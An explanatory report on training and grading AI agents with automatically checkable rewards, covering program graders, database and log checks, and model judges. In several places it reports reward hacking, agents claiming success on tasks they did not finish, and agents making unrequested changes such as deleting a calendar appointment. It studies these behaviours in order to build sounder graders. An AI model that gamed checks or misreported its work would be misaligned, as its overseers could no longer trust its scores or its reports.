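# Automatically Checkable Feedback for Training AI Agents on Computer Tasks

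## Tasks, environments and graders

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by running commands, editing files, or clicking and typing in an application. Nearly every current agent is built on a large language model, a neural network trained first to predict text and then to be useful. Part of that later training now works by trial and error. Developers write a task in a sentence or two, let the model attempt it many times, have a computer check each result, and adjust the model to make the behavior that led to passing results more likely. Learning from scored attempts is called reinforcement learning. When the score comes from an automatic check, researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

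A *task* is a written instruction with a starting state and a grader. The *environment* is the software the agent acts in, including the actions it allows and a way to reset it. The *grader*, which many papers call a verifier, is the program or model that scores an attempt, and the score is the *reward*. Usage varies a good deal. In early 2026 Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment-building startups for the research group Epoch AI, and found that some call a single container with one task an environment, while others mean a whole collection of containers. In traditional reinforcement learning, the environment also includes the reward rule. Keeping the two separate is more practical for computer tasks, because a faithful copy of a spreadsheet program can easily come with a grader that accepts the wrong answer.

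### One attempt from start to finish

In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the agent works in a copy of Excel and must turn a raw dataset into a pivot table showing revenue by region. Each attempt begins with a reset, which opens the same workbook with the same data. The agent receives the instruction and an observation, such as a screenshot or a structured listing of what is on the screen. It chooses an action, such as clicking a menu, the spreadsheet changes, and the agent receives a new observation. This repeats until the agent declares itself finished or reaches a limit on steps or time. The grader then compares the table with a reference solution and returns a number, in the simplest case 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

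One complete attempt like this is a *rollout*, and the ordered record of every observation and action in it is a *trajectory*. If the grader accepts 3 of 10 rollouts, the agent's *pass rate* on the task is 30 percent. The pivot-table grader gives an *outcome reward* because it scores only the end result. Developers sometimes add a *process reward*, which scores how the agent got there. The pivot-table grader can be a *program grader*, which is ordinary code. Other program graders run a program's tests or read a database. For results that code cannot easily assess, developers use a *model judge*, a language model or vision-language model that scores the attempt. It often scores against a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria with points.

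The agent in the spreadsheet example is a *computer-use agent*, which works through screenshots, clicks and typing, and sometimes commands. A coding agent works mostly through text commands and needs no mouse. A mathematics problem needs almost no environment, because the model writes an answer without changing anything outside itself, and the grader compares that answer with a key.

Running and grading an attempt does not by itself change the agent. The conference organizer AI Engineer distinguishes the environment, the runner that executes attempts, the verifier and the learner, and notes that the same task can be used for testing and later for training. An employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

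### What training does with the score

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how probable each next word or action is. After a batch of rollouts, the training algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. In the main experiment of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems before every update, and training ran for 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts. Training needs this many attempts partly because each reward carries so little information. A zero on the pivot table task could mean either a wrong column or a missing table, and if every attempt at a task scores zero, the algorithm has no success to reinforce.

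In imitation, by contrast, a developer collects trajectories of successful work, often by people, and trains the model to predict each next step. Language-model developers call this supervised fine-tuning, and older work on computer control calls it behavioral cloning. The model can learn from every step of an example, and as Barber and Denain note, one good trajectory is enough to train on, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts that differ in score. But somebody has to produce the examples. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that the quality of the human examples caps what the model can achieve, and that human solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that lead to a right answer. In practice developers mix the methods, often using successful rollouts from reinforcement learning as examples for later imitation.

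Reinforcement learning can also take its reward from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second network (the reward model) to predict which answer they would prefer, then uses that prediction as the reward. This method suits qualities such as helpfulness, which no simple program can test. However, the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained against it for a long time tends to find answers that it scores wrongly. DeepSeek used reward models for general conversation in the finished version of R1, but confined preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that more steps with these rewards could lead the model to exploit the reward model.

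*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the key advantage of RLVR is the absence of reward-model error, and names one remaining way to fail, a solution that passes the check without being correct. This description fits a mathematics problem with an answer key. It is less reassuring for computer tasks, where weak tests can accept many bad solutions, and it no longer applies when the grader is itself a language model.

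### Why computer tasks suit automatic checks

Software state is data, so a script can read a file, a database row or a setting and compare it with the result the task requires. A developer can copy the whole starting state and run hundreds of attempts side by side. If an agent deletes customer records by mistake, a reset restores them. Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues at DeepMind argued in *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) that computer control scales better than robotics or fusion reactors because nearly everything in it is already digital. Live services are harder to use for training because a flight price can change between two attempts, and an agent that really buys the ticket may be unable to undo the purchase. This is one reason developers often train agents in copies of websites and applications.

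Checking a result also often takes much less work than producing it. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. The gap depends partly on preparation. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but once a developer has written tests with good coverage, checking each further solution takes little effort. An answer key does the same for a competition problem. The developer prepares the tests or the key once and can then score millions of attempts.

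Some work is no easier to check than to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A new diet takes a moment to propose and years to test. Wei also claims that any layperson could quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly, which seems too generous. A layperson would notice a broken button, but probably not a security hole or a fault that appears only when a million people log in at once. In computer tasks, part of the result is often easy to check and part is easy to overlook.

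A check used as a reward has to be correct. A *false positive* scores a failed attempt as a success and a *false negative* scores a success as a failure, and training on either pushes the model the wrong way. The check also has to take little time and compute, because training calls it so often. Wei asks for verification within seconds and for many solutions at once. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the lack of large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering, where the model improved little over its predecessor, to long evaluation times. The check should also be repeatable, always giving the same final state the same score, so that a difference between two rewards reflects a difference between two attempts.

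A grader must also be hard to exploit, which is a stricter demand than being correct on ordinary work. A test that catches every mistake a human programmer is likely to make can still fail against a model that has made thousands of attempts to pass it, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including unintended shortcuts. Researchers call exploiting such shortcuts *reward hacking*. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named robustness against it as the most important quality of an environment, and one used the word "soundness" for the requirement that a high reward mean a solved task.

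Wei goes further and proposes a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy its solutions are to verify. The supporting evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei acknowledges, a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular, so there are few comparable measurements of progress on hard-to-check work. The law is plausible as a description of where training is easy, but solved benchmarks cannot establish how badly training does on tasks that are hard to check.

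### From World of Bits to DeepSeek-R1

Researchers were training agents on checkable computer tasks before today's language models existed. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) built a platform on which agents completed web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. The two main difficulties they identified were collecting a large and varied set of tasks and giving each task a well-defined reward that stayed reproducible as the web changed. To address both, they had crowdworkers write questions and demonstrate how to answer them on real websites, while the platform stored the web traffic. Agents could then practice offline on an approximation of each site as it was when recorded.

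Agents trained by imitation and reinforcement learning completed a range of these tasks but scored poorly. An agent that starts by clicking at random almost never books a flight by accident, so it rarely earns a reward to learn from. Demonstrations were also scarce. According to Humphreys and colleagues, the 2017 study had only 17 hours of human data, and imitation alone solved just 5 percent more tasks than random behavior. They collected over 2.4 million demonstrations from 77 people, some 6,300 hours of work, on MiniWoB++, a suite of 104 small browser tasks that extends World of Bits. With imitation and reinforcement learning together, their agent matched the average human score across the suite, while either method alone did worse. They were able to do only one training run per condition, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the result fits the view that an agent needs some competence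 before trial and error can improve it.

Benchmark builders moved toward more realistic software. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) cites WebShop, which simulates an online store; WebArena, which offers realistic websites; and OSWorld (2024), which sets open-ended tasks in real computer environments. Researchers designed these benchmarks mainly to measure agents, but a benchmark with a resettable environment and an automatic grader already has most of what training requires.

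Language models supplied the missing competence. According to Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the standard recipe for training them at the start of 2025 had three stages: pretraining on text, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. A fourth stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, was already emerging. Willison (2025) dates its beginning to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Two months later, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave the method its name. It kept the usual setup for learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts covered mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school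 mathematics problems, the small version of the model rose from 84.3 to 87.6 percent, and the version with 70 billion parameters stayed at 93.5.

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, made the method standard. For the experimental model R1-Zero, the company skipped supervised fine-tuning and rewarded only correct answers and a prescribed format, without constraining how the model reasoned. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. The model's responses grew longer as it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, which nobody had taught it step by step. DeepSeek attributes the result to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, applied to a pretrained model that already had the potential. It also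 allowed responses of up to 65,536 tokens (pieces of words), whereas Lambert and colleagues had set a limit of 2,048. The two projects differ in too many ways to credit any one of these factors, but the contrast suggests that the checking rule alone does not explain DeepSeek's result.

R1-Zero's outputs also mixed languages and were hard to read, and DeepSeek brought back human-style examples and reward models to build the finished R1. The method's spread did not slow. By the spring of 2026, *The Past Is Not Past* (2026) described RLVR as the dominant paradigm, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) described it as the dominant paradigm for reasoning models.

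Extending this kind of training to agents took more work, because an agent's attempt can involve dozens of actions in software that somebody has to build, run and reset. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, but DeepSeek expected that to change soon because environments for tool use did not seem hard to build. WebAgent-R1, a 2025 system cited in the web-agent benchmark *MAG* (2026), applied reinforcement learning to tasks that take several steps on a website. When Barber and Denain did their interviews, mathematics and coding were still the most plentiful sources of tasks, but office work such as expense reports, spreadsheets and customer records was growing quickly.

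It is unclear how much work checkable feedback can cover. *DeepSeek-R1* predicts that machines will surpass people at tasks a verifier can evaluate effectively, and gives writing as an example of work for which a dependable reward is hard to construct. Better graders may extend checkable feedback to much of that work, or the checks may become too expensive or too easy to fool. It is also unclear how the training affects an agent's abilities outside the tasks it practices. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger wherever checking is easy. Whether that happens depends on *transfer*, meaning improvement on tasks and environments outside the training set, and on whether the remaining gaps leave these systems less general than a person.

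## Checking results with a program

When a task ends with an answer, such as the number of orders a shop received in March, the simplest program grader compares the answer's text with a stored one. The grader has to allow for differences in form, because "1204", "1,204" and "There were 1204 orders" are all correct. The graders in *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks, first strip formatting marks and extra spaces from the answer and ignore capitals and accents. Separate functions then check for an exact match, required or forbidden words, a number, or a list. A search for "10" matches only whole words, so "100" does not pass. These simple functions cover 229 of the benchmark's 231 goals.

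A strict comparison rejects correct answers over their wording, while a loose one can accept an answer that lists every candidate. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) describes a human review of every run the automatic grader had marked as a failure. The reviewers changed a failure to a success where the agent had demonstrably done the task and the grader had rejected it because of formatting or an overly strict match. WebArena, the parent benchmark, also has a "fuzzy" option that uses a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, as *WebChoreArena* (2025) explains. WebArena's remaining checks compare the final web address, or the contents of chosen page elements, with expected values.

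### Running tests

The grader runs code instead of comparing its text, since two correct programs may have almost no lines in common. A unit test calls one piece of the program with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scheme that most coding benchmarks now follow. Its 2,294 tasks come from the public history of 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. A user reports a bug in an "issue", and a developer responds with a "pull request", a set of changes that fixes the bug and often adds tests for it. The issue text becomes the agent's instruction, and the code from before the fix becomes the starting state. The developer's tests, which the agent never sees, serve as the grader.

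Jimenez and colleagues sorted the tests by running them twice, first on the old code and then with the developer's fix applied. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail the first time and pass the second, so they check whether the reported problem is gone. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both times, so they check that what already worked still works. An agent that stops a crash by removing the feature that crashed might pass the first group, but it would probably fail the second. The agent's change solves the task only if every test in both groups passes. A missing test or a change that the grader cannot apply to the code counts as a failure.

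Tasks often have many more tests for existing behavior than for the fix itself. A median of 51 additional tests check existing behavior, but 60 percent of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test to check whether the agent fixed the bug.

Some fail-to-pass tests fail at first only because they call a function that the developer's fix introduces, and nobody reading the issue could guess its name. Jimenez and colleagues discarded such tasks. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which presents an automatic pipeline for building tasks with fail-to-pass tests, uses the name "error2pass" for tests that cannot run before the fix because a function or dependency is missing. It recommends leaving them out because they make a model look weaker than it is.

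### Inspecting files and databases

Most office work comes without tests, so when an agent fills in a spreadsheet or changes a setting, the grader has to check what the software stored. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks of this sort on an Ubuntu desktop, using programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice, the email client Thunderbird and the image editor GIMP.

Each OSWorld attempt runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can return to a saved snapshot. Setup restores the snapshot, copies in the files the task needs, and then runs commands to prepare the desktop, for example by opening a presentation at page five. Many of the tasks begin in the middle of somebody's work, as real requests for help do. Saving a separate snapshot for each task would have been simpler, but each one takes up gigabytes.

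When the agent stops, a post-processing step saves open files or reopens certain programs, because an unsaved edit is not yet in any file. A "getter" function then collects the evidence and an "evaluator" function scores it. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the getter reads the browser's cookie data and the evaluator looks for any that belong to Amazon. For a spreadsheet, the evaluator may compare the whole file with a reference copy or check one property, such as whether a row is frozen. Some programs' state is hard to reach, so Xie and colleagues had to decrypt Thunderbird's account data and write an extension for the code editor VS Code. They produced 134 evaluator functions and spent about two hours per task writing and examining the check, compared with one hour on the setup steps. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for instance because the feature no longer exists, and the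 agent earns the reward for these by declaring failure.

Business applications usually keep their state in a database, which makes results easier to check. Gym Anything's *Tasks and Checks* describes a task in Moodle, a platform for running courses, where the agent must enroll a student in a biology class. A setup script resets the database and creates the student and the course. After the attempt, the grader queries the same database to check whether the right student is in the right course. Such a query can catch errors that no user would notice. In one case in *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, the screen looked correct and the agent reported success, but a stored field had the wrong type, as when a program saves a number as text.

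However, a query about one record does not check the others. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) therefore compares the whole database before and after the attempt. Its 224 tasks run in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. For each task, the task author lists the changes a solution must make and the fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Any other insertion, deletion or edit fails the attempt. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a similar comparison with a prepared "golden" database for 507 customer-service cases. This comparison catches duplicate tickets and edits to unrelated orders. In both designs, the task author must anticipate every change a correct solution might make. Developers use state checks in training as well as in benchmarks. For example, NVIDIA's *Real-World Environment* applies them in a simulated office with email,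 a calendar and customer records.

### Reading the log

A log grader examines what happened during the attempt. For example, the data company Scale AI's guide for task builders describes checking that the log contains a click on the save button. This kind of check can easily fail a successful attempt, because the agent may have saved the file with a keyboard shortcut. The same guide advises builders to check outcomes instead of particular sequences of clicks.

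*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) uses six mock websites that record an event whenever the application registers a step. When an agent adds an item to the basket, for example, the event includes the item and the quantity. An agent can pick a date from a pop-up calendar or type it, and the site records the same event. Each task has a list of required events, which can usually occur in any order. For quantities, the last event counts, so an agent that adds two cartons of milk and then a third fails a task that requires two. The log can also be used to check an agent's claims. One agent declared all 152 tasks finished, but the required events were present for only 59 percent of them.

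Log graders are the hardest to get right because they depend on the agent taking a route the designer expected. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes how a system called Baya can create a requested forum post without sending the browser request that a log-based version of WebArena checks for, so the grader misses the post even though it exists. For such tasks, the researchers went back to WebArena's older checks, which test the outcome.

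### One task and its grader

An agent might receive the instruction "move Tuesday's budget meeting to Thursday at 3 pm and tell the attendees". The environment is a copy of a calendar and email application, with its clock set to Monday, December 7, 2026. The user's calendar already has a call that overlaps with the new time.

| Record | Starting state | Target state |
|---|---|---|
| Event 17, "Budget meeting" | Tue Dec 8, 10:00–11:00, with Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev | Thu Dec 10, 15:00–16:00, with the same four people |
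| Event 22, "Supplier call" | Thu Dec 10, 15:30–16:00 | Unchanged |
| Sent messages | None | Each of the four people has a message with the new day and time |
| All other events and contacts | As created by the reset | Unchanged |

A short grader could give 0.4 for the move, 0.1 for each person told, and 0.2 for leaving everything else alone:

```
before = copy of the database after the reset
after  = copy of the database when the agent stops
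people = before.event[17].attendees
score  = 0

m = after.event[17]
if m exists
   and m.start == "2026-12-10 15:00"
   and m.end   == "2026-12-10 16:00"
   and m.attendees == people:
       score = score + 0.4

for each person in people:
    if a new message to person gives the new day and time:
        score = score + 0.1

allowed = changes to event 17's start, end and last-update time,
          and new messages to people
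if every difference between before and after is in allowed:
    score = score + 0.2

return score
```

Suppose three agents attempt the task. The first moves the meeting and emails all four people, which earns 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0. The second moves the meeting but tells nobody, and gets 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The third does everything the first did, but also deletes the overlapping supplier call to make room. It fails only the last criterion and scores 0.8.

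This ranking is hard to defend because the third agent scored higher than the second, even though it removed an appointment and the second only left out an email that the user can still send. An agent that does nothing would score 0.2, because an untouched calendar contains no unwanted changes.

### All-or-nothing and partial scores

One remedy is to give points only for what the user asked for, and to set the whole score to 0 if the agent makes an unwanted change. The middle column below does this, giving 0.5 for the move and 0.5 for the messages. The last column gives 1 only to a perfect attempt.

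| Attempt | Weighted sum | Unwanted change cancels the score | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the meeting, tells all four | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Moves the meeting, tells nobody | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Moves the meeting, tells all four, deletes the supplier call | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Pysklo and colleagues report both of the stricter kinds of score. For each task, let *clean* be 1 if the attempt made no unexplained change and 0 otherwise, *n* the number of required conditions, and *k* the number that the attempt met. The attempt passes if *clean* = 1 and *k* = *n*. The partial score for a set of tasks is the sum of *clean* × *k* divided by the sum of *n*. Models can rank differently on the two scores. When the agents had no documentation, Grok 4.1 Fast had a partial score of 74.9 and passed 52 percent of tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash had a partial score of 73.8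 and passed 67 percent. Grok evidently got much of the way through many tasks that it did not finish. The partial score also gives more weight to tasks with more conditions, which could account for some of the difference.

All-or-nothing scoring suits tasks in which an almost correct result is useless. In one of Emelyanov and colleagues' tasks, an agent that books a train ticket at the wrong fare meets six of the seven conditions but scores 0, which is probably right. But this scoring also discards information about how attempts fail. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that SWE-bench treats a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and no usable fix at all as the same failure. OSWorld allows fractional scores for partly achieved goals. In training, these let the algorithm distinguish between failed attempts, but they also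 reward an agent for completing only the easy parts of a task, so the weight of each part must reflect how much the user would care about it.

Under either rule, a zero should mean that the agent failed. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project that trained a model to paint with code. The grader originally returned zero when rendering timed out or a scorer was unavailable, as if the painting were bad. The developer, Sergio Paniego, changed it to return no score in those cases and left the affected attempts out of training.

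### What one sentence leaves open

The meeting grader contains several decisions that are not in the instruction: the meeting keeps its length and attendees, the overlapping call stays, and "tell" means sending a message that gives the new day and time. Most people would agree with all of these, but the agent has to infer them, and the grader enforces them even if the agent doesn't.

Several solutions may also be equally good. An agent could create a new event on Thursday with the same title and attendees, and delete the old one. The user would see the same calendar, but the grader would search for event 17 and find nothing. It would give this attempt no points for the move and count the deletion as an unwanted change. Searching by title would fix that, but the grader would then also accept a replacement that lacks the original's notes and attachments. An agent could also tell people about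 the move through a chat application that the grader doesn't check.

Tests can require details that the task description leaves out. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a SWE-bench task in which a date selector in the web framework Django crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The issue's only request is to stop the crash, but the test fails unless the function returns exactly "0-0-0". An agent that returned the submitted values, as the selector already does with other invalid dates, would fail, even though that is a reasonable fix. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models check SWE-bench Verified for this fault, and both flagged 23 percent of its tasks, although people had already screened them for such problems.

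*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks with complete instructions and on six variants of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or absent. The graders still checked all the original requirements, including those the agent could no longer see. Over 20,160 runs with five models, unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points compared with the full instructions. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Some of the drop in completion came from agents that stopped to ask a question, because the experiment never answered them. Part of the fall in compliance is also expected, since agents were graded on rules they had not been clearly told. Still, the result is a warning to task builders that if a grader does not check a constraint, a run that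 violates it will look like an ordinary success.

Agents also have trouble finding the right object. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that when coding agents received vague instructions for running computer systems, they acted on the wrong target mainly because the target was ambiguous. The best-known figures on this problem come from Calendar Gym, a simulated Google Calendar with more than 25 operations, built by the AI company Turing. It uses OpenEnv, an open-source framework from Meta and Hugging Face that gives different environments the same basic commands: `reset()` starts an attempt, `step()` submits an action and returns the result, and `state()` reports the current state. The environment's developer still has to write the task and its grader.

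Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that agents in Calendar Gym succeeded 89 percent of the time when the instruction contained the calendar's exact identifier, and 41 percent when it described the calendar in ordinary language. Both figures come from a single scenario, "Grant Alice access to Bob's project calendar", although the Agentic AI Foundation presents them as a result about tasks in general. Bob has several calendars, and agents that failed took the first match without checking it, or made up an identifier. The paper does not name the model or give the number of attempts.

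The result shows that the same database change can become much harder when the agent has to work out which record the instruction refers to. It does not show that the grader was wrong or that the ordinary wording was unfair, since looking up Bob's calendars is part of the job. One scenario cannot establish a general rate, and Turing did not test whether training would close the gap. When task builders write identifiers into the instruction, they remove doubt about what the check should accept, but they also remove the need for the agent to find the right record, a skill that real users will expect.

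That scenario is also vague about what access Alice should get. A sample grader in Turing's article counts the rows in which Alice has the role of "writer" or "owner" on Bob's project calendar, and passes the agent only if there is exactly one. Under the scenario's wording, it would reject an agent that gave Alice read-only access and accept one that made her an owner.

Authors often miss such gaps because they already know the answer. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) recommends that the author's own solution investigate the problem as an agent would have to, starting from the instruction alone. A solution that goes straight to the answer probably relies on something the instruction omits. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, also tests its graders, which must accept the reference solution and other valid solutions and reject deliberately flawed ones. The graders accepted all 96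 reference solutions in a random sample and all 85 alternative ones, and rejected all 42 defective submissions. The defective submissions were empty deliveries and reports without the files they described, so this audit provides little evidence about whether the graders catch subtler mistakes.

### What the final state does not show

Checking only the end state doesn't reveal how the agent reached it, so it cannot enforce a required method. In one OSWorld task, the instruction was to use GIMP to cut a section out of a video, but the agent used the command-line tool ffmpeg, which could produce an identical clip. Whether the method matters depends on why the user named GIMP.

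Reading data does not change most databases, so an agent that opens a confidential file on its way to a correct result produces the same final state as one that does not. Huang and colleagues therefore check completion and compliance separately. In a task about directory permissions, an agent that uses a forbidden credential source fails the compliance check even if the final permissions are correct. The action log contains the evidence of the violation.

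Comparing the calendar before and after the task can also miss changes that the agent later reverses. If the third agent in the meeting example had deleted the supplier call and then restored it exactly, the comparison would find nothing wrong, even though the supplier might have received a cancellation notice.

The comparison also covers only what somebody thought to copy. Pysklo and colleagues can examine every table because they built the applications as databases. Xie and colleagues worked with a whole operating system and report that they found no efficient way to detect side effects. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes an audit of the requests agents sent to business software. On tasks that only required finding information, an agent working through a terminal made an unrequested change in 9 of 465 cases, and an agent with a fixed set of tools did so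 in 2 of 466. These rates are low, but the tasks were short and all on one platform. Unlike a state check, the audit covers the requests and the software's replies but not the final contents of the database.

The final state also doesn't include what the agent tells the user. An agent can move the meeting correctly but report the wrong day, and the grader above would still return 1.0.

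## Judging results with a model

Searching the agent's closing message for the word "Thursday" would catch some wrong reports, but it would also accept "I could not move the meeting to Thursday." Understanding such a sentence takes a language model, so developers use models as judges for this and for much larger parts of grading. The judge receives the instruction and a record of the attempt, usually screenshots and a list of actions, and returns a verdict or a score.

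Developers often have no choice but to judge results with a model. A company that trains an agent on somebody else's website cannot query the site's database. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSReward* that hand-written checks also do not apply to stored trajectories, because no running environment is left to inspect. Some requests have no single right result. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) give the example in *AgentHorizon* of a logo that satisfies the user without matching a reference image pixel for pixel.

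Program graders can also pass work that a user would reject. A slide deck may contain every required figure and still have text running off the page. A check of the final state doesn't cover the steps the agent took to reach it, so *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) uses model judges to decide which subgoal the agent was pursuing at each step and whether it made progress.

### Judges that review a recording

*WebVoyager* (2024), a benchmark of tasks on live websites, used the vision-language model GPT-4V as its judge. The model received the task, the agent's responses and the last few screenshots, and decided whether the agent had finished the task. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested this design on 300 tasks across 136 websites, where people had labeled the runs of six agents. Even with the newer model GPT-4o, the judge agreed with the human labels only 73.9 percent of the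 time. A main cause was that the judge often accepted invented claims in the agents' final answers.

Xue and colleagues built WebJudge to avoid this. It first lists the task's key requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those above a threshold. It judges the run from the task, the key requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, but not the agent's final answer. With o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge's verdicts matched human verdicts on 85.7 percent of runs, compared with 78.7 percent for WebVoyager's judge. Because WebJudge doesn't use the final answer, it cannot detect when an agent does the work and then misreports it.

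*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 1,302 expert-labeled attempts at tasks from five web benchmarks. Precision was the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded, and recall was the share of successful attempts that were accepted. No judge reached 70 percent precision, so more than three in ten of the attempts each judge accepted were failures. The benchmarks' own grading programs had 83.8 percent precision but only 55.9 percent recall, in part because they rejected correct answers over their wording.

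The judges' mistakes were often simple. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge concluded that the agent had bought it. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. WebJudge later reached 82.0 percent precision on the same benchmark, but Xue and colleagues describe that version as overly conservative, with relatively low recall.

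Newer models are better judges. Sun, Cheng and their coauthors tested 27 models on 1,019 human-labeled trajectories from websites, phones, Ubuntu and Windows. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7 percent of the time, and its reported rates imply a precision of about 86 percent. On the 284 hardest trajectories, it was right 69.7 percent of the time. A judge that rejected everything would have done about as well, because 70 percent of those attempts had failed. In two-thirds of all their errors, the judges accepted an incomplete task. A majority vote among the three best judges helped by only about one percentage point, because they tended to fail on the same trajectories.

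Sun and colleagues varied the judges' input to find out what determined their verdicts. Using different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions lowered it by 7.2 points on average and reversed 22.7 percent of verdicts. They conclude that judges rely on the agent's narrative, which would explain why confident false claims succeed. But removing the reasoning alone lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, so much of what the judges used was the plain list of actions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that judges depend on text than that they trust the agent's story.

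### The Universal Verifier, step by step

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, published in April 2026, addresses these weaknesses by splitting the judgment into many smaller judgments. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that it consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, which one researcher refined by hand over three weeks.

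The system first writes a rubric from the task alone. In early versions, the same model call wrote the rubric and scored the attempt, and it tended to pick criteria that the attempt already met. Models also add requirements that the task doesn't state. One task was to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also asked for ticket information and two kinds of links. The attempt earned 5 of 9 points and failed. With those three criteria removed, it earned 5 of 6 and passed.

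Criteria must also be independent, so that an agent loses points for each mistake only once. One agent had to report the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest last name, and it chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for choosing the wrong man but not for the next step, because it reported Timberlake's net worth. Some criteria are conditional. If a task asks for the price of a window seat on a direct flight, the price criterion applies only if a direct flight exists.

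Next, a model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and the system keeps the few most relevant to each criterion. In a long attempt, the evidence for a price and for a delivery date may be fifty steps apart, and a judge that sees only the last screenshots may miss both. A model then writes down what each selected screenshot shows about the criterion. In *EVIDENT* (2026), the same judge, rating the same trajectories, reached 89 to 97 percent agreement with people when a model extracted the evidence first, and 58 to 72 percent when the judge worked from raw screenshots.

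The system scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and text and then with evidence from the screenshots. When they conflict, the screenshots take precedence. In one case, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2 percent. The research abstract it had opened gave 2.8 percent, and the system caught the error in the second scoring.

A separate step looks for side effects, which a rubric written in advance cannot list. For example, an agent asked to compare shipping costs for a car part put the part in the shopping cart. Side effects lower the process score according to their severity and almost always make the outcome a failure.

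The *process score* measures how well the agent carried out the parts of the task. Let *A* be the set of criteria that apply, *eᵢ* the points earned on criterion *i*, and *mᵢ* the maximum for that criterion. Then

*process score* = (Σ *eᵢ*) / (Σ *mᵢ*), with both sums over the criteria in *A*.

In the window-seat example, the agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the flight search, 7 of 7 for establishing that direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the price. Its process score was therefore 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the price criterion would have been excluded from both the points earned and the points possible, and the score would have been 9/9.

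The *outcome score* is a yes or no from another model call on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that reaches the right product and then hits a login wall can earn full process credit if it reports the problem clearly, but the outcome is a failure because the user has no product. Minor discrepancies, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, are ignored, but adding a warranty the user did not request counts as a failure. These rules reflect the researchers' assumptions about what users want, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

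Judging a typical attempt this way, with 47 screenshots and three criteria, took 65 model calls, although 47 of them could run in parallel on a smaller model.

### How often it agrees with people

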